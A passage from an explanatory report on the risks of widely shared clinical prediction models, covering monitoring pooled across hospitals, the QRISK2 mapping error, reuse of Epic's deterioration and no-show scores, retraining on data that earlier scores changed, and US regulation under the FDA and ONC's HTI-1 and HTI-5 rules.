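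When accuracy appears to fall, a hospital should check the model's inputs first, and then whether staff are treating more of the flagged patients, before it retrains or withdraws the model.

### What one hospital cannot see

Suppose an update mishandles one laboratory value, and the model's sensitivity falls from 60% to 50% at every hospital that uses it.

| | One hospital | 200 hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- |
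| Sepsis cases after the update | 50 | 10,000 |
| Expected number flagged at 60% sensitivity | 30 | 6,000 |
| Range that chance can explain | 24 to 36 | about 5,900 to 6,100 |
| Expected number flagged at 50% sensitivity | 25 | 5,000 |

After the update, the single hospital would flag 25 cases on average, which is near the bottom of the normal range. It would flag few enough to raise suspicion (23 or fewer) only about a third of the time. The pooled count from all 200 hospitals would fall far outside its normal range. If each hospital sees 50 cases in five and a half months, the 200 together see about 60 a day, so they would have enough cases to spot the drop after about a week.

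Hospitals can pool data this way even if each has retrained the model and chosen its own threshold, because each reports only how many sepsis cases it had and how many its own alert flagged.

If the alert stopped working completely at one of the 200 hospitals, the pooled sensitivity would fall by only 0.3 percentage points, so whoever holds the data must also compare each hospital with its own past. Each round of comparisons would flag about six hospitals by chance, and somebody would have to call each one to check. Pooling also does not correct for prevented cases. If alerts bias the figures in the same direction everywhere, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

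The vendor is in the best position to notice when a model gets worse, because it knows which site runs which version, and Epic already supplies a standard validation tool. But a vendor has a reason not to publish bad news about its own product. Wong and colleagues got their accuracy figures for Epic's own tests of ESM v2 from a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people at the company in February 2025. Hospitals choosing between versions should not have to depend on figures obtained this way.

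*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) suggests that policymakers consider requiring vendors to set up monitoring after launch. The paper concerns radiology, but its argument also applies to a model that hundreds of hospitals use. Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, has proposed that hospitals retest devices periodically, and less often once they prove stable. The testing would not reveal the vendor's code to hospitals or patient data to the vendor.

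A neutral organisation could also hold the results. Schabacker said in November 2026 that ECRI had received an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use over time, and was looking for hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable or budget. The contract covers AI-enabled devices, so it may not reach predictive models that vendors supply without FDA clearance.

### Reporting errors one at a time

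Hospitals already report faulty infusion pumps and drug mix-ups. In 2026 ECRI extended its reporting network, which dates from 1972, to errors involving AI. Staff can report a wrong or unsafe output confidentially and for free, whether or not it reached a patient. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate, share their findings with the person who reported it, and publish a hazard report if other hospitals are at risk. By November the network had begun to receive reports about AI.

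ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly hospital quality and safety leaders, and 31% said they had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading. Another 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small, and people who had seen a problem may have been more likely to respond. The large share who were unsure is probably the most useful finding, because knowing about such errors is part of these respondents' jobs.

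Reporting works best for errors that somebody can see. A nurse can report a score of 90 for a healthy patient, but a missed case produces no alert, so the nurse has nothing to report unless someone later checks what the model was doing. In the earlier example of the unmapped oxygen row, a score of 12 would have seemed reassuring. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that reports triggered by incidents are poorly suited to gradual decline, because no single day stands out. Hospitals need both incident reports, which can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure, and pooled counts, which can reveal faults that nobody noticed at the bedside.

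### Securing the update channel

Attackers can exploit a channel that delivers software to hundreds of hospitals. In 2020, attackers who had broken into SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, hid malicious code in one of its updates, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. A tampered predictive model could be harder to spot than ordinary malicious code, because a model is mostly a long list of numbers, and changing a few of them still produces plausible scores. Localisation creates another vulnerability, because anyone who can alter a site's historical records can influence the model trained on them.

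The usual defence against tampered updates is a digital signature, which lets the customer confirm who sent a file and that nobody has altered it since. It would not have helped SolarWinds' customers, because the company itself had signed the tampered update. As a useful extra check, a hospital can keep a few hundred invented patients on file with their correct scores. After every update, staff run these patients through the model and compare the results with the scores the vendor lists for that version. This would also reveal an honest mistake or an unannounced change, though it could miss tampering that affected only rare patients. A site that has retrained the model has to record its own reference scores on the day of training.

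When the model runs on the vendor's cloud, the hospital never handles the model file, so it has no signature to check. Comparing scores is then the main check its own staff can do.

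## What new risks come from many hospitals and many uses depending on one model?

A predictive score is easy to reuse. Once a vendor has built the model, other hospitals can switch it on, and staff can apply the score to decisions the vendor didn't intend it for. Other software can take the score as an input, and developers can train later models on data from patients whose care the score changed. These are all forms of downstream reuse, and each has a documented case.

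| Kind of reuse | Documented case | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More sites | QRISK2, a heart-risk score in about 2,600 British general practices | One mistake produces wrong scores everywhere |
| New purposes | Epic's deterioration index for COVID-19 patients; no-show scores for double-booking | The score answers a different question from the one staff are asking |
| Input to other software | The deterioration index inside a model that also reads chest X-rays | A change to one model alters the other |
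| Training data for later models | SPARRA, Scotland's emergency admission score | The new model learns from patients whom the old one helped |

### One mapping mistake in 2,600 practices

British general practitioners (GPs) use QRISK2, which estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, to help decide whom to offer statins. ClinRisk developed it, and TPP built it into its record system, SystmOne. QRISK2 and SystmOne used different clinical codes. Some codes were missing, and translating between the two sets introduced more errors. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that the errors affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 at each practice, and that some of the errors could date from 2009.

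The equation was sound. Geddes explained in *QRISK2 review process*, a letter from NHS England to GPs, that scores were wrong only when the software took a patient's details from the record. A doctor who cleared the form and typed in the details got the right score. The fault resembles the unmapped oxygen row in the earlier example, except that here one mapping served every practice. Epic's customers map their own inputs, which is tedious but confines an analyst's mistake to one health system.

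Most of the errors were small. In a 2016 statement the MHRA, Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, judged the overall risk to patients to be low. The main concern was patients whose scores had wrongly crossed a treatment threshold, and TPP expected only a handful of them to need an appointment.

### The same average, a different spread

If 100 hospitals each run their own model, and each model has a 5% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year, about five hospitals will have a faulty model that year. If all 100 share one model with the same 5% chance, the average is still five a year, but in 19 years out of 20 no hospital has a faulty model, and in the other year all of them do.

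Real installations fall in between, because hospitals share the vendor's code but do their own mapping. The last row assumes a 4% chance of a local fault at each hospital and a 1% chance of a shared one.

| | Average number of hospitals with a fault | Chance that none has one | Chance that all 100 do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate models | 5 | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| One shared model | 5 | 95% | 5% |
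| Shared code, local mapping | 5 | 1.7% | 1% |

A fault shared by many hospitals creates added risk when those hospitals depend on one another, although its spread does not change the harm to an individual patient whose sepsis goes unflagged. If sepsis alerts fail at 100 hospitals at once rather than five, the vendor's engineers must divide their attention among 100 sites. If the fault causes false alarms, every hospital in a region may order extra blood tests and antibiotics in the same week.

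How long a fault lasts matters at least as much. If five hospitals each have their own faulty model and take a year to find the problem, the total is five hospital-years of bad scores. If 100 hospitals share a faulty model and somebody finds the fault within a month, the total is 8.3 hospital-years, but this happens only one year in 20, so the average is 0.4 a year. If the shared fault lasts seven years, as the QRISK2 errors did for some patients, the average is 35. Sharing a model therefore reduces expected harm if shared faults are found sooner than local ones, which is the practical case for pooled monitoring.

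The strongest argument for a shared model is that one fix can reach everyone. QRISK2 shows this too, since correcting 2,600 separately built calculators would have been far harder. After TPP identified the errors in April 2016, it disabled the calculator at every SystmOne practice on the MHRA's direction. GPs who opened it saw an error message that sent them to the online version, according to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*. TPP then created new mappings with help from the MHRA and the national health data agency, and built reports that listed each practice's affected patients and their recalculated scores in four priority groups. The data agency traced people who had since moved to practices with other record systems.

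The repair was still incomplete for patients who had taken statins because of a score that was too high and whose new score was low. Statins lower cholesterol, which lowers the score, so nobody could work out what their untreated score would have been. Geddes advised GPs by letter to explain this to these patients and let them choose whether to continue.

A vendor can fix a shared model at every site at once only if it controls every installation. TPP could switch off its calculator everywhere in one step, but Epic's customers decide when to install a new version, and many were still running ESM v1 three years after its replacement came out.

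### Does the research on monoculture apply to hospitals?

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) suggests this happens partly because few of them can afford to build their own. Most of the research is about hiring, so whether a result applies to hospitals depends on its assumptions.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that employers who all adopt one algorithm can end up with worse hires overall, even if it is more accurate than the methods they used before. When two firms hire one after the other from a shared ranking, the second firm takes the next name on the list, mistakes included. If the second firm has its own ranking, it brings fresh information about the remaining candidates. This result depends on firms competing for the same people. A hospital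 in Boston that flags a patient does not take that patient away from a hospital in Atlanta, so the argument gives hospitals little reason to avoid a more accurate shared model.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) defines outcome homogenisation as the same people getting a bad result from every decision maker they meet. Its measure divides the share of people whom everyone fails by the share expected if failures were unrelated. For example, if models at two hospitals each miss 40% of sepsis cases and their misses are unrelated, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of sepsis patients who pass through both hospitals will be missed twice. If both models miss the same patients, 40% will be missed twice, and the measure is 0.40 ÷ 0.16 = 2.5.

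The measure assumes that each person is assessed by every decision maker, as a job applicant might be. Most patients with sepsis go to one hospital, so the assumption fits only those who transfer between hospitals or return often.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture excludes more people even in hiring. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or many. They concede that this changes if firms hire everyone above a fixed score, because different algorithms then give a candidate several chances to pass. Sepsis alerts also use a fixed threshold, so a patient who transfers has a better second chance of being flagged if the receiving hospital uses a different model. Where capacity is fixed, as at the Wisconsin falls clinic with its limited weekly places, the choice of model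 affects who gets help but not how many people do.

The concern about groups applies more directly to hospitals, because patients can be affected without visiting more than one. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023) tested Epic's deterioration index on more than 5 million predictions for 13,737 patients in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*. The index performed worse for patients who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. If that weakness comes from the model and not from the hospitals studied, these patients get poorer warnings wherever the index is used. If hospitals used many different models, the weaknesses would probably differ from place to place.

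Localisation may reduce shared failures, depending on what hospitals still share afterwards. In Bommasani and colleagues' experiments, models trained on shared data reliably failed more of the same people. Starting from one shared base model gave mixed results, and retraining all of it led to less overlap in failures than training only a new final layer. The experiments used standard fairness datasets and image and language models, so they are only suggestive for hospital records. A localised ESM v2 learns from the site's own patients but keeps Epic's design, inputs and definition of sepsis, so every site will still share any mistakes that come from these, such as treating unsuspected sepsis as no sepsis.

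Hedden and Raghavan also argue that many algorithms combined into one can do as well as the same algorithms used separately. A hospital could try this by running several models on each patient, but it would probably gain little if they all learned from the same records. The latest version of SPARRA combines several models trained on the same Scottish data. The combination had an AUROC of 0.7987, compared with 0.7982 for the best single model.

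### The deterioration index and COVID-19

When the pandemic began, hospitals needed to know which COVID-19 patients were likely to get worse, and many already had a score that seemed to predict this. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021) reports that more than 100 American hospitals had Epic's deterioration index, and that doctors widely used it to support decisions about these patients although nobody had evaluated it independently.

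At the University of Michigan, the index ranked COVID-19 patients as well as it ranked others. Patel and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.80 for both the 607 patients with the disease and the 21,740 without it. In a separate study of 500 patients, the AUROC was only 0.63. The index may have done well at some hospitals and badly at others, but the samples are small, and Patel and colleagues rate the Michigan COVID-19 results as prone to selection bias.

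Even where the model still ranked patients well, similar scores corresponded to different risks. Among 13,750 general inpatients in San Diego, 16% of those who reached a threshold of 60 went on to deteriorate. Among 392 COVID-19 patients in Michigan, 74% of those who reached 69 did. The thresholds and definitions differ a little, but a much larger share of the COVID-19 patients deteriorated overall (26% against 12%), which by itself would make alerts more likely to be correct. A nurse who had learned on an ordinary ward that most alerts are false would have been badly wrong to assume the same for the COVID-19 patients.

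The index could also have misled staff who used it for a different decision. In the Michigan group of 392 patients, about 103 deteriorated. The threshold of 69 caught 40 of them (39%), along with 14 patients who did not deteriorate, which is useful for choosing whom to see first. But if the hospital had treated everyone below 69 as safe to move to a ward with fewer nurses, it would have been wrong about 63 of those 338 patients, nearly one in five.

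Moving patients based on a low score raises another problem, because a model learns how patients fared under the care they actually received. If patients with low scores did well partly because nurses checked on them every few hours, the score estimates their risk with those checks and is a poor guide to their risk without them.

### No-show scores and double-booking

Epic also supplies a score for the risk that a patient will miss an outpatient appointment. A clinic can use it to double-book a slot when the first patient seems unlikely to come. Missed appointments are expensive. Murray, one of three University of California San Francisco researchers who examined a no-show model built into a record system, estimated that about a quarter of a million slots are lost each year, according to HealthLeaders. But if both patients turn up, each may wait longer or get a shorter visit. The researchers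 warned that these longer waits and shorter visits would fall on people who are already worse off, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations*.

*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* explains that software that books by predicted attendance gives shared slots to the patients it rates least likely to attend, who in the United States are more often Black. Murray objected to predicting no-shows from characteristics such as ethnicity, religion and financial class. Dropping these characteristics may not be enough, because *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows* notes that past attendance can also carry the effects of disadvantage. Someone who missed two visits for lack of transport gets a high no-show score, and then a crowded appointment when they do come.

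Double-booking is harder to defend when the no-show score is inaccurate. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* tested one such model at 12 community clinics of a safety-net health system in Texas, where patients missed 23% of appointments, and Patel and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.58. If the scores of patients who came and patients who did not follow bell curves of equal width, about 30% of the highest-scoring fifth would miss their appointments. Two of these patients booked into one slot would therefore both arrive about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

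The evidence on how this harm arises is clearer than the evidence on how many patients it has affected. The same kind of score can also help patients. Melchionna's *AI Can Help Improve Clinical Attendance Among Minority Patients* describes a study at MetroHealth in Cleveland in which staff phoned the patients predicted to be most likely to miss their appointments. Fewer patients missed them, and the gap between racial groups narrowed, mainly because access improved for Black patients.

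If a no-show prediction is wrong, a needless phone call takes a few minutes of staff time, while a needless double-booking burdens the patient. The score also does not show why someone might miss an appointment. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* defines an unbiased algorithm as one for which patients with the same score have the same basic needs. A man who has recovered and a woman who cannot afford the bus may have the same no-show score, but only the man can safely miss the appointment.

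### When one model feeds or disturbs another

*Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration* reports an experiment that combined Epic's index with information from chest X-rays, starting from the highest index score in each four-hour period. A hospital that used such a model would depend on Epic's index both directly and through the combined score. If Epic released a new version with a different spread of scores, as it did when ESM v2 replaced ESM v1, the combined model would keep running on scores that no longer meant what they did in training.

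Models can also affect each other when neither uses the other's score. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* points out that a policy of ordering more lactate tests can mislead a sepsis model. An alert from another model can have the same effect. In a hypothetical hospital, doctors order lactate tests for 100 of every 1,000 patients, and 25 of those 100 deteriorate. A new sepsis alert prompts tests for another 120 patients, of whom six deteriorate, so the share of tested patients who deteriorate falls from 25% to about 14%.

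| | Before the sepsis alert | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with a lactate order | 100 | 220 |
| Of those, number who deteriorate | 25 | 31 |
| Share who deteriorate | 25% | 14% |

A deterioration model that learned from the first column will overestimate the risk for most of the 220 patients. Nobody has changed the model, so an analyst who checks only its version history will not find the cause.

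Leaving doctors' orders out of a model's inputs reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. MCURES, the Michigan model, relies mostly on measurements such as breathing rate and blood gases, but it also uses the position of the head of the bed and whether the patient's oxygen sensor reads continuously. A nurse may change either one in response to another alert.

Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated such effects in 2023 using 130,000 critical care admissions at two health systems in New York and Boston, as described in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* When two models scored patients at the same time and clinicians acted on one, the other's predictions became obsolete because they were based on the patients' condition before treatment. The researchers concluded that each prediction should use freshly gathered data, though they acknowledge that this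 can be costly or impractical. Models that run every 15 minutes partly meet this condition, but a nightly score does not, nor does a new score that relies on a blood test from before treatment.

The study was a simulation, so it shows that the effect can happen, but not how large it would be in a working hospital. Staff often ignore alerts, which would weaken the effect. But a hospital that turns on dozens of a vendor's features at once has many more than two models that could interact.

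### Assistants that read the record

In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a connection that lets clinicians ask ChatGPT about patients in their hospital's Epic system, such as what has changed since the last visit. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) names seven launch partners, including Boston Children's Hospital and the large hospital chain HCA Healthcare. The connection is read-only, so ChatGPT cannot place orders or change the chart.

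OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* lists clinical notes, medications, conditions, encounters and laboratory results among the information clinicians can review. Risk scores are not on the list, so there is no public confirmation that the assistant reads them. It could read them if a hospital chose to give it access to risk assessments, which are a record type in FHIR, the data-exchange standard. It could also find a score that a doctor had written in a note ("sepsis score 12, will observe"), since it reads notes.

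A score that arrives this way comes without the model version that produced it, the site's threshold or the score's age. The assistant might therefore describe a 12 as low when the local threshold is 14 and the patient's blood pressure has since dropped. A nurse who sees a low score on the patient list and then reads in a summary that sepsis is unlikely may also take these as two opinions, when the summary is only repeating the score.

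OpenAI reports that physicians rated the assistant's responses safe in 99.1% of 4,363 ratings across 27 clinical uses, leaving about 39 ratings that were not. The company does not say whether any of the cases involved a risk score, so the result does not establish how well the assistant handles one.

### The old score in the new model's training data

SPARRA predicts whether a person in Scotland will have an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. The national health agency has used the third version of SPARRA to calculate scores every month since about 2012 for almost the whole population, and GPs can look up their patients' scores. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, built a fourth version from the records of about 4.8 million residents between 2013 and 2018, when GPs could already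 act on scores from the third.

Retraining a model that predicts hospital admissions carries the same danger as retraining a sepsis model on records that its own alerts have changed. Suppose people with a certain condition have a 30% chance of admission. Version 3 gives them a score of 30, their GPs arrange extra care, and the rate falls to 20%. Version 4 learns from those years and gives them a score of 20, because the extra care worked. If version 4 replaces version 3, GPs see the lower score and may stop the extra care, and the rate would return to 30%.

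Liley and colleagues propose showing GPs the higher of the two scores. Patients with the condition would keep their score of 30, but scores would be slightly less accurate overall and would overstate some patients' risk. This is a sensible stopgap, but the agency would have to keep the old version running, and the same problem would arise with a fifth version, this time with two earlier versions to account for.

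A model can also distort the data used to build models of other outcomes. In the Mount Sinai simulation, using a model to prevent sepsis also prevents some deaths, which makes the hospital's records misleading for training a later model to predict death. The four health systems that tested ESM v2 had all used ESM v1's alerts before, so the records used to retrain v2 may well include patients whose care was affected by those alerts. The distortion was probably small because ESM v1 mostly flagged patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis, but a better model would cause more distortion.

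Monoculture is a real concern for hospitals because, if they all run the same model, none will be producing records of what happens to similar patients without its alerts. Epic Cosmos, a research database that pools records from Epic's customers, covers more than 270 million patients, according to Kukhareva and colleagues. A developer could use a pool like that to train on unaffected patients if the data showed which sites had which alerts switched on, and when.

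### Testing four remedies

A vendor or hospital could state what a score is for, limit who sees it, keep a register of its uses, or have software check that the patients being scored resemble those the model was built for. Each would have helped with some of the documented cases.

| | QRISK2 mapping error | Deterioration index for COVID-19 | Double-booking | Old scores in training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
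| Stated intended use | No | Only if it named decisions as well as patients | Yes, if schedulers followed it | No |
| Limits on access | No | No | Partly | No |
| Register of uses | Only afterwards, to trace reports | Yes, to know whom to warn | Yes | Yes, if it recorded which patients the score affected |
| Check on the patients scored | No | Yes | No | No |

A statement of intended use takes little effort to write, but it has to be specific. A statement such as "for adults on hospital wards" would have covered most COVID-19 patients, while "for deciding whom to assess first, not for deciding who needs less care" would have ruled out the riskiest use. QRISK2 came with exclusions, among them people with type 1 diabetes and people over 85, whom doctors should treat as high-risk without a calculation. Software can enforce exclusions by refusing to produce a score, which is more reliable than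 expecting busy doctors to remember them.

Access limits control who sees a score but not how they use it. A clinic could show no-show scores to the staff who phone patients and hide them from the staff who fill the schedule, but in a small clinic these are the same people. Tight limits would also have blocked the MetroHealth team's calls unless someone had thought to allow them.

A check on the patients being scored would have shown in March 2020 that the wards were filling with people on oxygen. Such a change should prompt a new test of the model, not an automatic shutdown, since an imperfect ranking may be better than none in an emergency. *Implementation of the COVID-19 Vulnerability Index Across an International Network* describes a good design for that test. Researchers tested the C-19 index, a score for severe COVID-19 that its developers had built from other patients' data, both on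 COVID-19 patients and on patients like those in the original data. The reuse is the problem if a score does badly only in the new group, but the model was weak to begin with if it does badly in both.

A register of where each score is used helps in the most cases, but it is the hardest to keep up to date, because at some hospitals a clinician can add a score to a patient list in a few clicks. It would work better if the record software generated the register by searching for every alert, list, report and outside program that uses a score. Vaid and his colleagues want hospitals to go further and track each patient whose care a prediction influenced.

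None of the four would have prevented the QRISK2 error, because GPs were using the right score for the right patients and the right purpose. Anyone who had entered a varied sample of patients into the online calculator and compared the results with SystmOne's would have had a good chance of finding the mismatch years before 2016.

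## What do regulators require of vendors and hospitals?

Testing, monitoring and keeping a register of uses cost money, so whether vendors and hospitals do them depends partly on what the law requires. In the United States, three parts of the federal health department share responsibility for regulating these models. The FDA decides which software counts as a medical device and needs its permission before sale. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the standards for certified record systems. The Office for Civil Rights enforces the ban on discrimination by hospitals that take federal money.

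### When is a score a medical device?

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device only if the software meets all four of the Act's conditions.

| Condition for staying outside device law | Does a sepsis score like Epic's meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors | Probably, because it uses values from the chart, but readings that arrive every few minutes from a bedside monitor start to look like a pattern |
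| It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's results or a clinical guideline | Yes |
| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Disputed |
| It lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software | Doubtful |

In guidance issued in September 2022, the FDA defined a recommendation to a professional more narrowly than the phrase might suggest. It excluded risk scores for a specific disease and support for time-critical decisions. One of its examples of a medical device was software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts staff.

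Independent review is difficult with any complex model. A doctor can see that a patient's blood pressure has fallen, but not how a long series of decision trees combined that reading with dozens of other inputs. Short warning times make it harder. At Emory, the median ESM v2 alert came less than two hours before sepsis, so a doctor who stopped to study the reasons for the score would use up much of that time.

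The FDA replaced this guidance in January 2026. Under the new version, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The change does not apply to urgent alerts, so the FDA still considers a sepsis alarm a device.

FDA guidance sets out the agency's view but does not bind companies or courts. In February 2023 an industry group, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, petitioned the FDA to withdraw the 2022 version, arguing that it added restrictions Congress had not written. The Act does not mention risk scores or time pressure when it describes recommendations, but it requires independent review, which is difficult when a complicated model issues an urgent alert. Epic has supplied both versions of its sepsis model without FDA clearance.

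The vendor's no-show score helps run a clinic, and the Act separately excludes administrative software. The deterioration index is much like the sepsis score, since staff have to act on it within hours. A readmission score leaves clinicians more time to think, so there is a stronger case that it falls outside device law. A hospital that turns on a vendor's whole suite may therefore be running some models that the FDA would consider devices and others that it would not.

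### A sepsis tool that went through the FDA

In April 2024 the FDA authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore through the De Novo route for new kinds of device. It was the first AI diagnostic tool for sepsis that the agency authorised. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, by Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, describes how the company developed and tested it.

The study of ImmunoScore covered only adults whose doctor already suspected an infection and had ordered a blood culture. The tool does not monitor every patient in the background. It uses a random forest with up to 22 inputs (age, vital signs and blood tests) to estimate the chance that the patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. The most influential input is procalcitonin, a blood marker that tends to rise in bacterial infections.

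The software sorts patients into four risk groups. Each group has a likelihood ratio, the number by which being in that group multiplies the odds of sepsis. At the three hospitals that had not helped develop the model, 151 of 698 patients had sepsis, so the odds before scoring were 151 ÷ 547 = 0.28. The top group's likelihood ratio is 8.3, so its odds become 0.28 × 8.3 = 2.3, or a chance of about 70%.

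| Risk group | Likelihood ratio | Implied chance of sepsis | Died in hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.1 | 3% | 0.0% |
| Medium | 0.5 | 12% | 1.9% |
| High | 2.1 | 37% | 8.7% |
| Very high | 8.3 | 70% | 18.2% |

ImmunoScore's AUROC at these hospitals was 0.81, below the 0.82 to 0.92 for ESM v2 at four health systems. But ImmunoScore's task was harder because all the patients it scored already had a suspected infection, whereas ESM v2's figures include many emergency patients with minor problems.

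The company had planned a single test group for the study, partly from hospitals whose patients it had used for training. At the FDA's direction, it separated the 393 patients at those hospitals from the 698 at new ones. Clinicians read the charts of both groups to decide who had sepsis. This is slower than the automated query used in most studies of Epic's model, but less likely to repeat a coding mistake.

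ImmunoScore also gives no result if any of several required measurements is missing, including the white cell count. If a hospital failed to map its white cell counts, staff would see no ImmunoScore result, whereas ESM v2 would keep producing plausible scores.

An FDA-authorised product does not necessarily have more evidence behind it than an unauthorised one. Wong and colleagues tested ESM v2 on more than 300 times as many encounters as ImmunoScore's outside test included. But ImmunoScore had that test before the FDA let the company market it, whereas the first independent validation of ESM v1 came about three years after its release. Neither company had to show that its product saved lives. The maker of an authorised product can also use a predetermined change control plan to get later updates approved in advance.

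### What HTI-1 required of record vendors

Until now, certification has been the main federal check on predictive models that do not go through the FDA. Certification is voluntary for vendors of record systems, but hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programme, which rewards the electronic exchange of records. About 96% of hospitals had certified software in 2021, according to ONC's proposal to change the certification programme in the Federal Register (2025).

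In January 2024, ONC added rules on predictive tools in a regulation known as HTI-1. *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary by the law firm Mintz, describes the rules as covering software that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Vendors did not have to offer such tools, but those that did had to give users enough information to judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

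For each predictive tool, the vendor had to provide 31 facts called source attributes, often known together as a model card. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health IT association, lists some of them, including who developed and funded the tool, what it produces, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and its training and testing data. Vendors had to write this information in plain language and let users reach it from the record, either on screen or through a link. They also had to analyse and reduce the risks of their tools. According to ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023), both duties began on 1 January 2025, along with a continuing duty to keep the information and risk practices up to date.

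HTI-1 set no minimum accuracy, and it let vendors mark some attributes as unavailable, including whether anyone had validated the tool on outside data. Epic could truthfully have listed the AUROC from its own tests of ESM v1, and a hospital would have had no warning that the AUROC at Michigan was much lower. A hospital could, however, have learned from the attributes which patients Epic had trained the model on and that nobody outside the company had tested it.

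### What HTI-5 removes, and when

ONC published the HTI-5 rule on 28 October 2026. It cuts 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises another seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The decision support criterion is one of the seven and remains in reduced form. The rule removes the source attributes for predictive tools, the risk management requirement, and the vendor's duty to keep both up to date (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

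The change is not yet in force. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a letter of 16 November 2026 from GAO, the audit office of Congress, gives the rule's effective date as 28 December 2026, except for three amending instructions that take effect on 1 January 2027. ONC's 2025 proposal tied the decision-support change to the general effective date and kept 1 January for other items, such as family health history. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, also gives 28 December for the provisions on predictive tools. HTI-1's requirements remain law until then, so they will have applied for almost two years.

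ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during patient care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. In the introduction to its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC adds that lighter certification should increase competition and leave vendors more time for what their customers need.

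Low use at the bedside is weak evidence that the cards were useless. The claim that clinicians rarely opened them is plausible, since a nurse whose patient's blood pressure is falling has no time to read about training data. But most of the public comments opposed removing the cards, and some pointed out that they were mainly for the people who buy, approve and oversee these tools. A committee deciding whether to switch on a sepsis model needs the information only when it makes that decision and at each update.

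The argument about cost is harder to assess. The health department values the savings at $1.55 billion, the present value of saving about $108 million a year forever, discounted at 7% a year (108.1 ÷ 0.07 = 1,544). That figure covers the whole rule, and Pennic gives none for the model cards alone. The savings also go to vendors. Hospitals that have to find the same information themselves will spend some of that money again, and hundreds of them may ask a vendor the same questions that one card would have answered.

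Nonalgorithmic notes that the FDA does not review many of the decision-support tools inside the electronic health record. Relying on the FDA for safety can therefore leave gaps. For example, the FDA regards alarms like Epic's sepsis score as devices, but Epic's score has no FDA clearance, and ONC will no longer require a description of it.

ONC did change other parts of its 2025 proposal, which would have removed certification criteria for access control, multi-factor authentication and other security functions. The final rule kept the basic privacy and security requirements. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification* (Landi, 2026) describes the final rule as significantly scaled back. The EHR Association (2026), the record vendors' trade group, welcomed several of ONC's adjustments and was still studying the rule when it was published. Its statement does not mention model cards.

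ONC's position has changed considerably in two years. *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), a leaflet ONC issued shortly before HTI-1's requirements began, encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and vendors to "show me the source attributes!" In June 2026, health department leaders summarizing responses to a federal request for information said the health sector wanted help governing and evaluating AI tools, according to Olsen (2026) in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*. Four months later, the department removed one of the few sources of information hospitals could use for that purpose.

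### What hospitals now have to ask for

Some vendors will probably keep publishing model cards, since they have already written them. Drummond Group, a company that tests and certifies health software, makes a similar point about the 2025 proposal in *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification*, where it suggests that contracts, other regulations and customer demand may preserve some of what certification drops. But a vendor can shorten or withdraw a voluntary card at the next update, so Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to ask for them again whenever the vendor changes the model.

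The published results on sepsis models suggest what a hospital should ask for beyond what HTI-1 required:

| What to ask the vendor for | Why it matters |
| --- | --- |
| The exact definition of the outcome, including when it starts | ESM v1 learned from billing codes and from the time when clinicians acted |
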